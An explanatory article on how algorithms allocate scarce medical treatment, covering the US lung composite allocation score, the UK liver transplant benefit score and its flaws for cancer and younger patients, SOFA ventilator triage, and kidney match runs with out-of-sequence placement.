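# When algorithms allocate medical treatment and staff carry out the decisions

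## What it means for an algorithm to allocate treatment

In several parts of healthcare, a formula or computer model determines who receives a treatment, how much of it, or in what order, while clinicians supply the data and carry out the result. Donated lungs in the United States are allocated this way. After a donor dies, staff at an organ procurement organisation, which handles donation in a region, enter the donor's blood type, tissue type and organ condition into a national computer system. The system searches everyone waiting for a lung, excludes patients who could not medically take this one, and ranks the rest by a score from 0 to 100. This ranked list of compatible patients for one donated organ is called a match run. Staff then send offers down the list. The top patient's transplant team has one hour to accept or decline, and if it declines, the offer passes to the next patient.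 *Is it really a list*, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the federal contractor that built the software, describes these steps. The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, also uses the term "match run".

An allocation algorithm is a fixed formula or trained model that determines who receives a treatment, how much they receive, or in what order. The implementing staff are the clinicians, assessors and coordinators who supply its data and carry out the resulting decisions.

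An algorithm can allocate treatment in three ways. In organ matching, it determines who gets a scarce treatment, so one patient's gain is another's loss. An algorithm that sets insulin doses determines how much one patient gets, without considering other patients. When an insurer's algorithm predicts how long someone will need a nursing home, the prediction determines how much care the insurer will pay for, so the patient's care is limited by a budget rather than by direct competition with another patient.

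Scarcity has a simple mathematical form. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treats healthcare as a problem of choosing under a limit. For a single resource, let uᵢ be the health gain if patient i receives it, πᵢ be 1 if the patient receives it and 0 if not, and C be the number of units available. The planner then has to

maximise Σ πᵢ · E[uᵢ], subject to Σ πᵢ ≤ C,

where E[uᵢ] is the expected gain. If C is large enough for everyone who would benefit, the order of patients makes no difference. Once C is smaller than that, an overestimate for one patient takes the treatment away from another.

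### From data to treatment

Organ matching, dosing and insurers' predictions all follow the same steps. Staff enter data, the algorithm computes a number, a ranking or threshold turns the number into an instruction, staff carry out the instruction, and exceptions and appeals deal with disputed cases. Different people can change the outcome at each step.

Whoever enters the data can change the result without changing the formula. Transplant teams decide who joins the waiting list and which donors each patient would accept. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 emergency, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes the allocation rules, told hospitals that they could stop offers for a patient by setting the acceptable donor age to a minimum of 98 and a maximum of 99. The patient kept gaining waiting time but would receive no offers. HRSA (2025) found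 that the practice had continued well beyond the emergency. In *Discontinuation of COVID-Era Practice Regarding* waitlist screening, the agency told hospitals to return to the approved way of making a patient inactive. Insurers' assessors have a similar influence. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news outlet STAT described one in a 2023 series that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. The assessor chose answers from menus about how well a man in his 80s could eat with a spoon and how much help he needed to reach the toilet, and the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

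Nobody at the bedside can change the computation. Committees of clinicians, patients, donor families and members of the public draft the US organ rules, and UNOS turns them into software. When OPTN's board voted in November 2025 to give distance more weight in the lung score, it changed the scores of everyone on the lung list, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) said hospitals did not need to do anything. For a private insurer's model, the company that owns the model controls the computation.

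Designers and managers usually choose the ranking or threshold, and two hospitals that buy the same model could treat different patients if they choose differently. Ferzana illustrated this by simulating 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy gave places to patients above a fixed level of predicted risk until the places ran out, and another gave them to the patients with the most to gain. Both policies used equally accurate predictions, yet the second produced 18 to 25% more total benefit. The percentages mean little outside the simulation, because Ferzana invented the patients and judged both policies largely by the quantity that the second was built to maximise.

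Even rounding is a choice of this kind. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the US kidney algorithm, recalled in Marketplace's *Who gets a kidney transplant* (2022) that UNOS data scientists once asked him how many decimal places a patient's score should have. Scores could go to 15 places, but a gap that small reflects no medical difference between two patients, so using it to decide who gets a kidney would present a moral choice as a medical finding.

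Staff then carry out the instruction, with a degree of freedom that depends on their job. Procurement staff send offers in the order of the list. Transplant teams can decline an offer because of the organ's condition, the patient's health that day or the logistics, and eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, a federal regulation, requires OPTN to preserve that ability. An override is a decision by staff to depart from the algorithm's output. A coordinator who skips the first five patients overrides the match run, but a surgeon who declines a lung does not, because the match run sets only the order of offers.

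Exceptions and appeals come last, and how much they can help depends on when they happen. A hospital that thinks the lung score understates a patient's need can ask a review board for an exception while the patient is still waiting. People in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people, have a five-stage appeal that starts with the insurer itself. Ross and Herman described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm predicted that she would stay in a nursing home for 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment, but by then she had spent her life savings.

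### Advisory, default and binding output

An algorithm's output is advisory when staff may ignore it. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* describes models that the Connecticut hospital group uses to estimate each inpatient's chance of leaving within 24 or 48 hours. Ward teams compare the prediction with the discharge date the physician expects and discuss any gap, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). A team that finds the prediction unconvincing can keep the physician's date.

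An algorithm's default output takes effect unless staff act against it. Many transplant programmes receive kidney offers that they would never accept, and each refusal takes time while the organ deteriorates. OPTN therefore built filters that skip a programme's patients when a donor falls outside what the programme usually takes. OPTN (2023) called the format "default, and not mandatory", because the filters switch on automatically but programmes can change or remove them. OPTN (2024) set the start date as 14 November 2024, with new filters every six months based on a year of past offers. The filters do not apply to children, medically urgent patients or patients whose antibodies rule out more than 90% of donors. OPTN (2025) noted that by August 2025 the system was applying these bypasses when it sent out offers. A committee member had pointed out that surgeons at small programmes may differ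 widely in what they accept, so a filter that suits the programme as a whole may screen out a kidney that the surgeon on call would have wanted.

An algorithm's output is binding when staff cannot change it. The Alliance, a US organ-donation group, reminds procurement staff that they must offer organs in the order of the match run unless an approved variance applies. The match run is therefore binding for them, but not for the surgeon who receives the offer. Because how binding an output is depends on both the output and the person using it, calling a whole system "advisory" can hide the fact that some staff must follow some of its outputs.

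### When a guide binds in practice

What staff do in practice depends on their formal authority, but also on how much time they have, how managers judge them and who takes the blame if things go wrong.

NaviHealth, the company whose algorithm produced Frances Walter's 16.6 days, belonged to UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, and managed nursing-home stays for several insurance companies. NaviHealth called the prediction a guide, and one of its physicians made the final decision on coverage. But internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and that in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the total for all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could use just under 101 between them, so a case manager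 who got one patient an extra week had to take most of those days from the other nine to meet the target.

Former case managers said that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, and that most of their requests for longer stays failed. UnitedHealth said it did not reward staff for using the tool to deny care. NaviHealth said that the target was one of several measures and did not govern the care of any individual patient. The documents establish that the target existed. It is less certain how often the target changed a decision, because the accounts of pressure come from a few former employees, one of whom said the company had fired her.

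Lack of time can have the same effect even without a target. Some transplant centres receive up to 700 kidney offers a month, according to *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*. OPTN (2023) noted that each offer needs a response within an hour and that a procurement organisation may be placing as many as eight organs at once. A centre handling that many offers has good reason to leave a default filter in place. Liability can also discourage clinicians from departing from the output, because they would have to defend a personal decision if the patient were harmed, whereas a clinician who followed the output could point to the tool.

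In practice, allocation can also depart from the rule. Procurement staff have to follow the lung match run, but in October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of order. The rise coincided with the introduction of the current type of score in 2023.

### Three kinds of algorithm

People write a scoring rule by hand, choosing which facts count and how many points each is worth. Anyone with the patient's data and the published rule can work out the result. The rule stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

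A statistical prediction model takes its weights from past cases, so one trained on clinicians' decisions learns what they did, whether or not they were right. Martinez, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance*, built several such models to predict whether a transplant team would accept a kidney for a given patient. They used 14.2 million past offers, in which teams refused about 105 kidneys for every one they accepted. Even the simplest model scored 0.83 on a common measure of how well a model separates likely from unlikely cases, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers set their best model to catch a tenth of the true acceptances, teams had accepted only 21% of the offers it flagged. About 26% of its predicted acceptances were correct for Black candidates, against 40% for white candidates, although teams accepted offers for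 the two groups at nearly the same rate. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

Some systems combine the two kinds. The lung score, for instance, applies weights that people chose to survival estimates that come from statistical models.

A language-model system is built around a model that learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Its developers then trained the model further to follow instructions. The system can question a patient in ordinary language, read clinical notes and write a recommendation with reasons. These abilities make it possible to automate parts of prescribing, as Utah began to do in pilots in 2026. The system accepts open-ended input, no table of weights explains a particular answer, and it may give a different result when the same facts are worded differently.

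These differences affect how people can check the output. A nurse can recompute a scoring rule for one patient. Testers have to run a prediction model on many patients and check the results group by group, because a single wrong prediction proves little. For a language-model system, they also have to vary the wording of the input and read what the system wrote, including the reasons it gave.

### Why health systems use them, and the main worries

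The most obvious reason to allocate treatment by algorithm is scarcity. About 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and only 28,000 organs become available each year, according to Medicare agency figures in Healio's *New federal model for increasing kidney transplants begins July 1* (2024). LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025) explains that one donor's match list may contain thousands of candidates. No committee could rank them in the hours that an organ remains usable.

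The main moral argument for allocating treatment by algorithm is consistency. Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just*, observes that two physicians may each exaggerate how ill their own patient is, and that a doctor's duty to the person in the room conflicts with fairness to people elsewhere. An algorithm would treat like cases alike whoever was on duty, and its rules would be open to public debate. Many doctors would welcome relief from these decisions. Robinson told Marketplace that in the 1960s, when dialysis was scarce, the physician Belding Scribner said he did not want to be the one deciding who lived. Segal cautions, though, that nobody should rely on algorithms to ration care until the technology has matured substantially. The public also cannot debate the rules when a company keeps its model secret.

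Health systems also hope to save staff time and money. Automatic filters screen out some of the hundreds of organ offers that transplant teams receive each month. In 2022 executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that had bought NaviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. That figure comes from the company selling the service, and savings alone do not show whether the care patients lost was necessary.

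A formula can contain moral choices that look technical. Robinson said that when doctors redesigned the kidney algorithm, they first wanted to maximise the total years of life gained, which would have put the youngest and healthiest patients at the front of the line every time. Models can also repeat past unfairness. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes early because they cannot pay, so a model that learns from past stays will treat a short stay as normal for people like them. If an insurer stops paying at the average length of stay, patients who are sicker than average lose the most. Patients often have no way to find out about these problems. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents people in Medicare disputes, said that she often saw the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint.

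## How scores rank patients for a scarce treatment

Any score that ranks patients needs a goal, and different plausible goals favor different patients. The British Liver Trust, a UK patient charity, describes three goals for allocating donated livers. Ranking by need favors patients who will die soonest without a transplant. Ranking by utility favors those who will live longest with one. Ranking by benefit combines the two by favoring those whose lives a transplant will extend the most. The US lung score adds up points for need, utility and other factors, such as distance and whether the patient is a child. The UK liver score ranks most patients by benefit alone.

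### The US lung score

The lung score, formally the composite allocation score, is a weighted sum of eight ratings:

score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₈R₈.

Each R is a rating from 0 to 100% for one attribute of the candidate, such as blood group. Each W is that attribute's weight, the most points it can add. The table shows the weights from the official guide, which HRSA updated on 7 May 2026. It also shows the points for two of the guide's invented candidates. One is a 16-year-old who is 91 cm tall and has antibodies against the tissue of almost every donor. The other is a 69-year-old who once donated an organ.

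| Attribute | Weight | What raises the rating | 16-year-old | 69-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.6111 | Fewer expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Survival after transplant | 23.6111 | More expected days alive in the five years after a transplant | 21.3 | 16.4 |
| Blood group | 4.7222 | Fewer donors with a compatible group | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Antibodies | 4.7222 | More donors ruled out by the candidate's antibodies | 4.7 | 0.4 |
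| Height | 4.7222 | More donors with lungs of the wrong size | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Childhood | 18.8889 | Joining the list before the age of 18 (all or nothing) | 18.9 | 0 |
| Earlier living donation | 4.7222 | Having donated an organ in the past (all or nothing) | 0 | 4.7 |
| Distance | 15.0000 | A shorter distance between the two hospitals | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Total | 99.9999 | | 67.6 | 40.7 |

The points are rounded, so a column may not add up exactly. The 16-year-old scores 27 points higher than the 69-year-old, even though the 69-year-old is in much more danger. Without a transplant, the younger candidate would be expected to live 347 of the next 365 days and the older one 200. Being a child accounts for about 19 points of the difference, and the difficulty of finding a compatible donor accounts for about 11.

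To get the urgency rating, the computer first estimates how many days of the coming year the candidate would live without new lungs. A statistical model starts with a reference patient's chance of being alive on each day. It then multiplies each of the candidate's characteristics (age, oxygen needs, how far they can walk in six minutes and so on) by a coefficient and adds the results to get a number, x. The candidate's chance of being alive on any day is the reference patient's chance raised to the power eˣ. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old with emphysema, x is about 1.12 and eˣ is about 3.06. On a day when the reference patient has a 99% chance of being alive, this candidate's chance is 0.99 to the power 3.06, or about 97%. Adding up the daily chances over 365 days gives the expected number of days alive.

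A formula then turns the days into a rating:

rating = (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24.

For a candidate with an expected 100 days, the exponent is 1 − 100/365, or about 0.726. Raising 25 to that power gives about 10.35. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 24 gives a rating of about 39%, and multiplying the rating by the weight of 23.6111 gives about 9.2 points. A candidate with an expected 300 days has a rating of about 3% and gets about 0.8 points.

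Because of the curve, differences in expected survival affect the score most when candidates are close to death. A candidate with 10 expected days gets 8 points more than one with 60, but a candidate with 310 gets only about 0.6 more than one with 360. The curve also gives most candidates far fewer points for urgency than readers might expect from its weight. A straight line would have given the 100-day candidate 17.1 points and the 300-day candidate 4.2.

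A less urgent candidate can outrank a more urgent one by being closer to the donor. The distance rating falls slowly to 85% at 400 nautical miles, then steeply to 25% at 1,000. Suppose the 100-day candidate's hospital is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, the 300-day candidate's is 400 away, and the two are otherwise identical. The first gets 3.75 points for distance and the second gets 12.75, which puts the 300-day candidate ahead by about half a point overall. OPTN voted in November 2025 to give distance more weight, which makes such reversals more likely.

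### Which parts are predictions and which are choices

Only the ratings for urgency and survival after transplant are based on predictions about the individual candidate. Together they account for 47 of the 100 points, and researchers can check the predictions against what happened to patients. The ratings for blood group, antibodies and height are based on counts of past donors. For example, HRSA's guide includes a count of 2,751 lung donors in 2019. All were compatible with candidates of blood group AB, but only 1,375 were compatible with candidates of group O, so group O candidates get all 4.7 points for blood group and group AB candidates get none.

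The weights are value choices. No study of survival could show that joining the list as a child should be worth four times as much as having donated a kidney. The shapes of the curves and the period over which the model counts survival are also partly choices. The designers could have used a straight line for urgency, as they did for survival after transplant. The previous lung score counted survival for one year after the transplant and the current one counts it for five, which gives more credit to patients whose new lungs are expected to last.

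If a hospital leaves a test result blank, the computer fills in a default. For some tests the default is a healthy value, and for others it is whichever value helps the candidate least. Candidates under 12 get no individual survival predictions. Instead, they receive fixed points based on averages for their age group, including 17.6 for survival after transplant.

Because the weights are public, critics can see exactly how much each consideration counts and argue about it. Fewer of the choices behind the UK's liver score are visible, and the most consequential one was a technical detail.

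### The UK transplant benefit score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, began ranking liver patients by benefit in March 2018. Until then, livers had gone to transplant centres by region, and each centre had chosen among its own patients according to need. The new National Liver Offering Scheme put most adults on a single list. A methods paper from 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines the transplant benefit score as the difference between two predictions:

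score = expected survival over five years with this donor's liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

The donor affects how long a transplant is likely to last, so the computer works out a new score for every patient each time a liver becomes available. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score uses 28 variables, 21 describing the patient and seven describing the donor. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this many variables make the score hard for doctors or patients to work out mentally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that centres have to keep sending in recent test results because the ranking depends on them.

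Survival without a transplant is harder to predict than survival with one. Under the old system, the sickest patients usually got a liver first, so they left the waiting-list data when their risk of death was highest. A model that dropped them would make waiting look safer than it is. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. They could do less about the shortage of long-term data. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the survival curve from year two to year five is based on very little data.

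The score ranks patients only for livers from donors who died after losing all brain function. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre and the doctors there choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records 6,147 livers from brain-death donors and 6,691 from heart-death donors between March 2018 and September 2025, although centres transplanted far fewer of the livers from heart-death donors. The scheme also sets aside a randomly chosen tenth of the livers it offers to routine patients. These go, in order of waiting time, to people with unusual conditions, such as unbearable itching, that ordinary measures of liver failure miss.

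### What happened in the first years

Before the scheme launched, statisticians reran past allocations under three rules. The first ranked patients by need, the second by survival after transplant, and the third by the difference between expected survival with and without a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the third rule gave the best balance of fewer deaths and more years of life. They then compared the scheme's first two years with the period before it. Deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), and patients lived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005). Survival after transplant did not get worse.

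That is good evidence that the new system as a whole did better than the old one, but weaker evidence for the score itself, because the UK moved from regional to national sharing the same day it introduced the score. A national list based only on need might have prevented many of the same deaths.

The longer record is also less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant found that the figure has since ranged from 6 to 12%, so the worst years look no better than the old system, although Covid-19 disrupted some of them. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

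### The fault that affected cancer patients

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), drew attention to a result that made no medical sense. Adding liver cancer to a patient's record, with nothing else changed, raised the patient's predicted survival without a transplant. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a smaller benefit from having one, so cancer patients ranked lower on the list. The score rarely directed livers to them in its first three years.

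The cause was hard to spot because the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and each could look reasonable by itself. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the problem appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both.

NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee had already noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting, and in November 2019 the agency set up a group to investigate. In a results paper with the same title as the methods paper, the agency tested 14 versions of the score on 1,194 patients from 2018–19. Cancer patients made up 21% of that list, but the version then in use placed a cancer patient first for only 5% of donors.

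One obscure setting had a large effect on how often cancer patients ranked first. The models adjusted for the year in which a patient joined the list, so somebody had to choose which past year to treat new patients as belonging to. With the same data, one version put a cancer patient first for 3% of donors when the baseline was the earliest year and for 21% when it was the latest.

The group rejected versions that placed cancer patients first for fewer than 10% of donors or favoured them beyond their share of the list. The version it recommended placed them first for 15%. In the simulation, this version resulted in 48 deaths, compared with 49 under the original score, but about 5% fewer total years of life. The group was in effect accepting this small loss in return for fairer access, even though the paper's stated subject was updating statistical estimates. The agency put new estimates into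 use in October 2022, almost three years after setting up the group.

### How a five-year limit can disadvantage younger patients

Because cancer patients tend to be older, the correction that gave them more priority also moved livers away from younger adults. In the 2018–19 sample, 51% of listed patients aged 17 to 29 had actually received a transplant. In the simulation of the recommended version, 39% of them did, while the proportion for patients in their sixties rose from 55% to 63%.

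A 2024 modelling study examined the effect of age on benefit scores. With the help of synthetic data, the researchers calculated scores for 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed over two decades. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' livers were equally diseased by standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was about 1,600 days for both groups. The gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

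The older patients' need may well be real, since a frail body copes less well with a failing liver. But the five-year limit excludes the main argument for giving younger patients priority, which is that a young person with a new liver may live for decades. Suppose an older patient would live nine months without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a younger patient would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 32 years and the older one about 11. If the count stops after five years, the older patient appears to gain four and a quarter years and the younger one only two, because both would still be alive at that point with a transplant.

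A somewhat longer period would not necessarily help. In this example, the older patient still comes first if the count runs for ten years, and the order reverses only after about 14. Real survival is probabilistic, so the change would be more gradual, but NHS Blood and Transplant would need reliable long-term data to capture most of a young patient's gain.

The five-year limit also undermines the reason for using a benefit score. Most patients who get a transplant survive for most of those five years, so the score's estimate of survival with a transplant hardly differs between them. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant, which is close to ranking by need. They found that the developers had chosen five years because the data were readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the launch,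 that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

The US lung score is similarly limited because it counts at most five years of survival after a transplant. Its designers partly made up for this by explicitly giving children almost 19 points. Neither score makes a similar adjustment for a 25-year-old.

People still disagree about how badly the UK score treats younger adults. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The agency's simulation shows a clear disadvantage for younger adults but does not support a claim that absolute, because the recommended version of the score still chose more than a third of the patients aged 17 to 29.

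Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet*'s correspondence pages. According to a reader's summary beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj's group argued that a low priority may be correct for young people with liver cancer, who tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also said the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. In the same exchange, Qu and Schmelzle noted that the measure of liver failure favoured by some critics has its own problems with cancer patients.

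These points are reasonable, and the second matters a great deal to anyone considering a return to the old system. But total deaths can fall while the remaining risk is distributed unfairly. The medical argument is about young patients with cancer, and the five-year limit also affects young patients without it.

### What the UK has changed

Since the 2022 update, NHS Blood and Transplant has made smaller adjustments. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. In October 2024 British Liver Trust (2024) announced that people whose long-term liver disease suddenly causes other organs to fail would get priority for the first time. Many of them are young adults, and 70% had been dying within 28 days. But the change helps a small group, who made up 22 of the 932 adults who joined the non-emergency transplant list in 2024–25.

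A full review of the scheme began in 2025. Seven patient organisations asked for independent scrutiny of the algorithm and a new look at the role of age, in a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They also wanted the score to include quality of life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, described secretly planning suicide after a couple of years on the list. A score based only on survival does not count such suffering unless it also shortens life.

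Judging by *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response of September 2025, the review's draft recommendations accepted much of this. They proposed a simpler score based on need, which would largely abandon ranking by benefit. The score would include measures of quality of life, and age would not enter it without adjustment. The recommendations also included a public calculator and a way for patients to appeal against their priority. The charity worried about delay because the agency had already left agreed changes undone for more than five years.

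By the end of 2025 the review was complete. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe as one of two people who would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter about implausible results and had also served on the agency's group that revised the estimates. Livers are still allocated through the existing scheme under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect on 3 October 2025. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a new score has replaced the old one.

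The agency has gone further on hearts, announcing on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. Children had previously come behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Doctors and families had campaigned against the rule because children were waiting five times as long as adults.

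### Scores for rationing ventilators

Scores for allocating donor organs rank people who may have waited for months. In the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals prepared to rank patients who needed a ventilator within hours, using a much simpler tool called the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six systems (the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), so the worst possible total is 24. Doctors introduced SOFA in the 1990s to describe how ill intensive-care patients were, long before anyone proposed using it to ration ventilators.

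The *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines*, which New York's State Task Force on Life and the Law published in 2015, describe such a system. The bedside team would collect the test results and pass them to a triage officer or committee that was not treating the patient. Among patients who needed a ventilator, those with a score of 7 or less would have the highest priority, and those above 11 the lowest. If several patients in the same band needed the last machine, the officer would choose at random. The officer would reassess each patient after 48 and 120 hours, and could withdraw the ventilator from someone who was not improving.

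Separating the two roles spares the bedside doctor from choosing between their own patient and a stranger. It also means the person deciding knows the patient mainly as a set of numbers, so errors in the score matter more. New York did not activate the plan in spring 2020, and most evidence about its likely effects comes from applying the score to past patients.

The largest concern is race. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, tested SOFA on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 US hospitals. About a quarter were Black. SOFA was only moderately good at separating patients who died from those who survived, with a result of 0.68 where guessing would give 0.5. It also overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. A Black patient could therefore lose a ventilator to a white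 patient whose real chance of survival was no better.

The researchers then simulated a widely used triage plan, in which 9.4% of Black patients would have wrongly missed the top priority group. A more detailed score based on laboratory results predicted deaths better overall, at 0.76, but was biased in the same direction. Part of the problem was SOFA's kidney points, which depend on creatinine, a waste product in the blood that tends to be higher in Black patients. Leaving creatinine out made the errors more equal between the two groups.

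## How staff carry out an organ ranking and depart from it

In the United States, procurement staff offer donated kidneys, like lungs, in match-run order, and transplant programmes accept or decline each offer for their patients.

### From match run to operation

Kidneys have no single composite score like the one for lungs. The computer first places each kidney in one of four quality bands using the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which runs from 0 to 100%. A lower KDPI means that the kidney should last longer. Each band has its own priorities, as He, Thomas and Reed (2026) explain in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. Waiting time counts most in the ranking. Children, patients who live nearby and patients whose antibodies rule out many donors also get priority, according to Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) in *Expedited Transplant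 Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*.

Procurement organisations often send a hundred or more offers in one round, as the chair of OPTN's kidney committee noted in August 2025. If a patient is 60th on the match run, her programme may therefore receive the offer at the same moment as the programmes of the 59 people above her. The programme reviews the donor's records and either declines or enters a provisional acceptance, which signals interest but doesn't commit it to taking the kidney. It has to give a final answer only when its patient is next in line, so a procurement organisation can hold many provisional acceptances even if no programme will take the kidney.

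Some programmes never see the offer, because their donor filters decline it automatically. A kidney that reaches position 100 has therefore not necessarily had 99 deliberate refusals, as Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*

Meanwhile the kidney deteriorates in cold storage without a blood supply. Under the current distance rules, kidneys placed in the normal order spend a median of 19 hours there, according to *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*. After a long delay, the kidney is more likely to go unused or to start working late, which leaves the patient on dialysis for a time after the operation.

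Pollack and colleagues found that about 20% of kidneys at the start of a match run were eventually discarded, rising to 58% among those nobody had accepted by position 100. Not all of the increase is due to delay, because the kidneys still on offer at that point were often worse to begin with.

Programmes also have reason to refuse kidneys that could help their patients. At most programmes, over 90% of patients and transplanted kidneys survive for at least a year, according to the American Society of Nephrology, a professional body for kidney specialists. With results that high, even a small drop can affect a programme's standing with OPTN, so some programmes are cautious about which kidneys they accept.

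### How staff change the ranking through its inputs

A programme can stop offers to a patient before any kidney becomes available. HRSA reported in a letter of 18 December 2025 that, in 2024 and 2025, over 700 active registrations at 16 centres had the pandemic-era setting that blocks offers, a donor age of 98 to 99. The agency had started looking into the setting in October, after a transplant organisation's audit found four heart patients with it.

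The centres said they had used it deliberately to protect their patients, who would keep gaining waiting time while temporarily unfit for a transplant. Five of the nine organisations that OPTN questioned in 2024 cited OPTN's own advice from 2020, which stayed on its website until at least September 2024. Waiting time raises a patient's rank, so the practice also affected everyone competing with those patients.

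Staff also had to remember to change the setting back. At one centre, a staff member's leave interrupted the audits meant to catch missed changes, and two candidates stayed blocked for longer than they should have. HRSA counted this as unintentional harm to patients.

The agency then searched for other settings that could block offers, such as a maximum donor height under four feet for an adult patient who was taller than that. It found 104 suspect registrations at 32 centres in data from 1 September 2025. Only 47 involved the donor's age, so centres had apparently corrected most of the 700 by then. HRSA said that the software could already warn staff about an extreme value or reject it, and that adding such limits should take little effort. In April 2026 OPTN's president told the board that a new workgroup would consider these checks and clarify when programmes should make a patient inactive.

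### How the record can change afterwards

Staff can also depart from the ranking after a programme has accepted a kidney. In a letter of 2 December 2025, HRSA described a practice called an "open offer", which it had learned about from Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation. A programme accepts an organ for one patient and then decides to give it to another of its patients, whom it had lined up as a backup. To make the records match, the procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no".

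The programme may have a good medical reason to skip a patient. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* examines the hypothesis that doctors do this when they judge that the patient would do better to wait and another needs the kidney now. But the altered record shows a refusal that never happened and hides the programme's choice between its own patients.

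HRSA found other unexplained changes in the raw data, including refusals that later became acceptances. The final match-run file keeps only the latest response for each patient. This can also affect research that uses these files to count departures from the list or to train models that predict which kidneys programmes will accept.

### The growth of out-of-sequence allocation

In most out-of-sequence allocations, procurement staff stop working down the match run and offer the kidney to a programme they expect to accept it. That programme can give it to any of its patients, whatever their rank. Programmes that staff skip may never learn that a kidney was available.

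Out-of-sequence kidney transplants were once rare. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* records 340 in 2020, or 2.3% of kidney transplants from deceased donors, and 2,931 in 2023. Yu and colleagues counted 4,595 in 2024. The most recent detailed figures, from He and colleagues, show a fall in the year to October 2025.

| Period | Out-of-sequence kidneys | Share of deceased-donor kidney transplants | Count by |
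|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 340 | 2.3% | *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* |
| 2023 | 2,931 | 15.8% | the same paper |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 22.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | 4,589 | 20.2% | He and colleagues |
| Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 3,807 | 16.8% | He and colleagues |

The three teams counted differently, so the rows do not form one series. Yu and colleagues searched staff's typed notes as well as the standard codes, and their figures for 2023 add up to 3,489 kidneys, about a fifth more than the earlier paper found. Part of the jump from 15.8% to 22.6% therefore comes from the change in method, but the growth since 2020 is far too large to be explained that way. The fall in 2025 is also real, since He and colleagues used the same method for both years.

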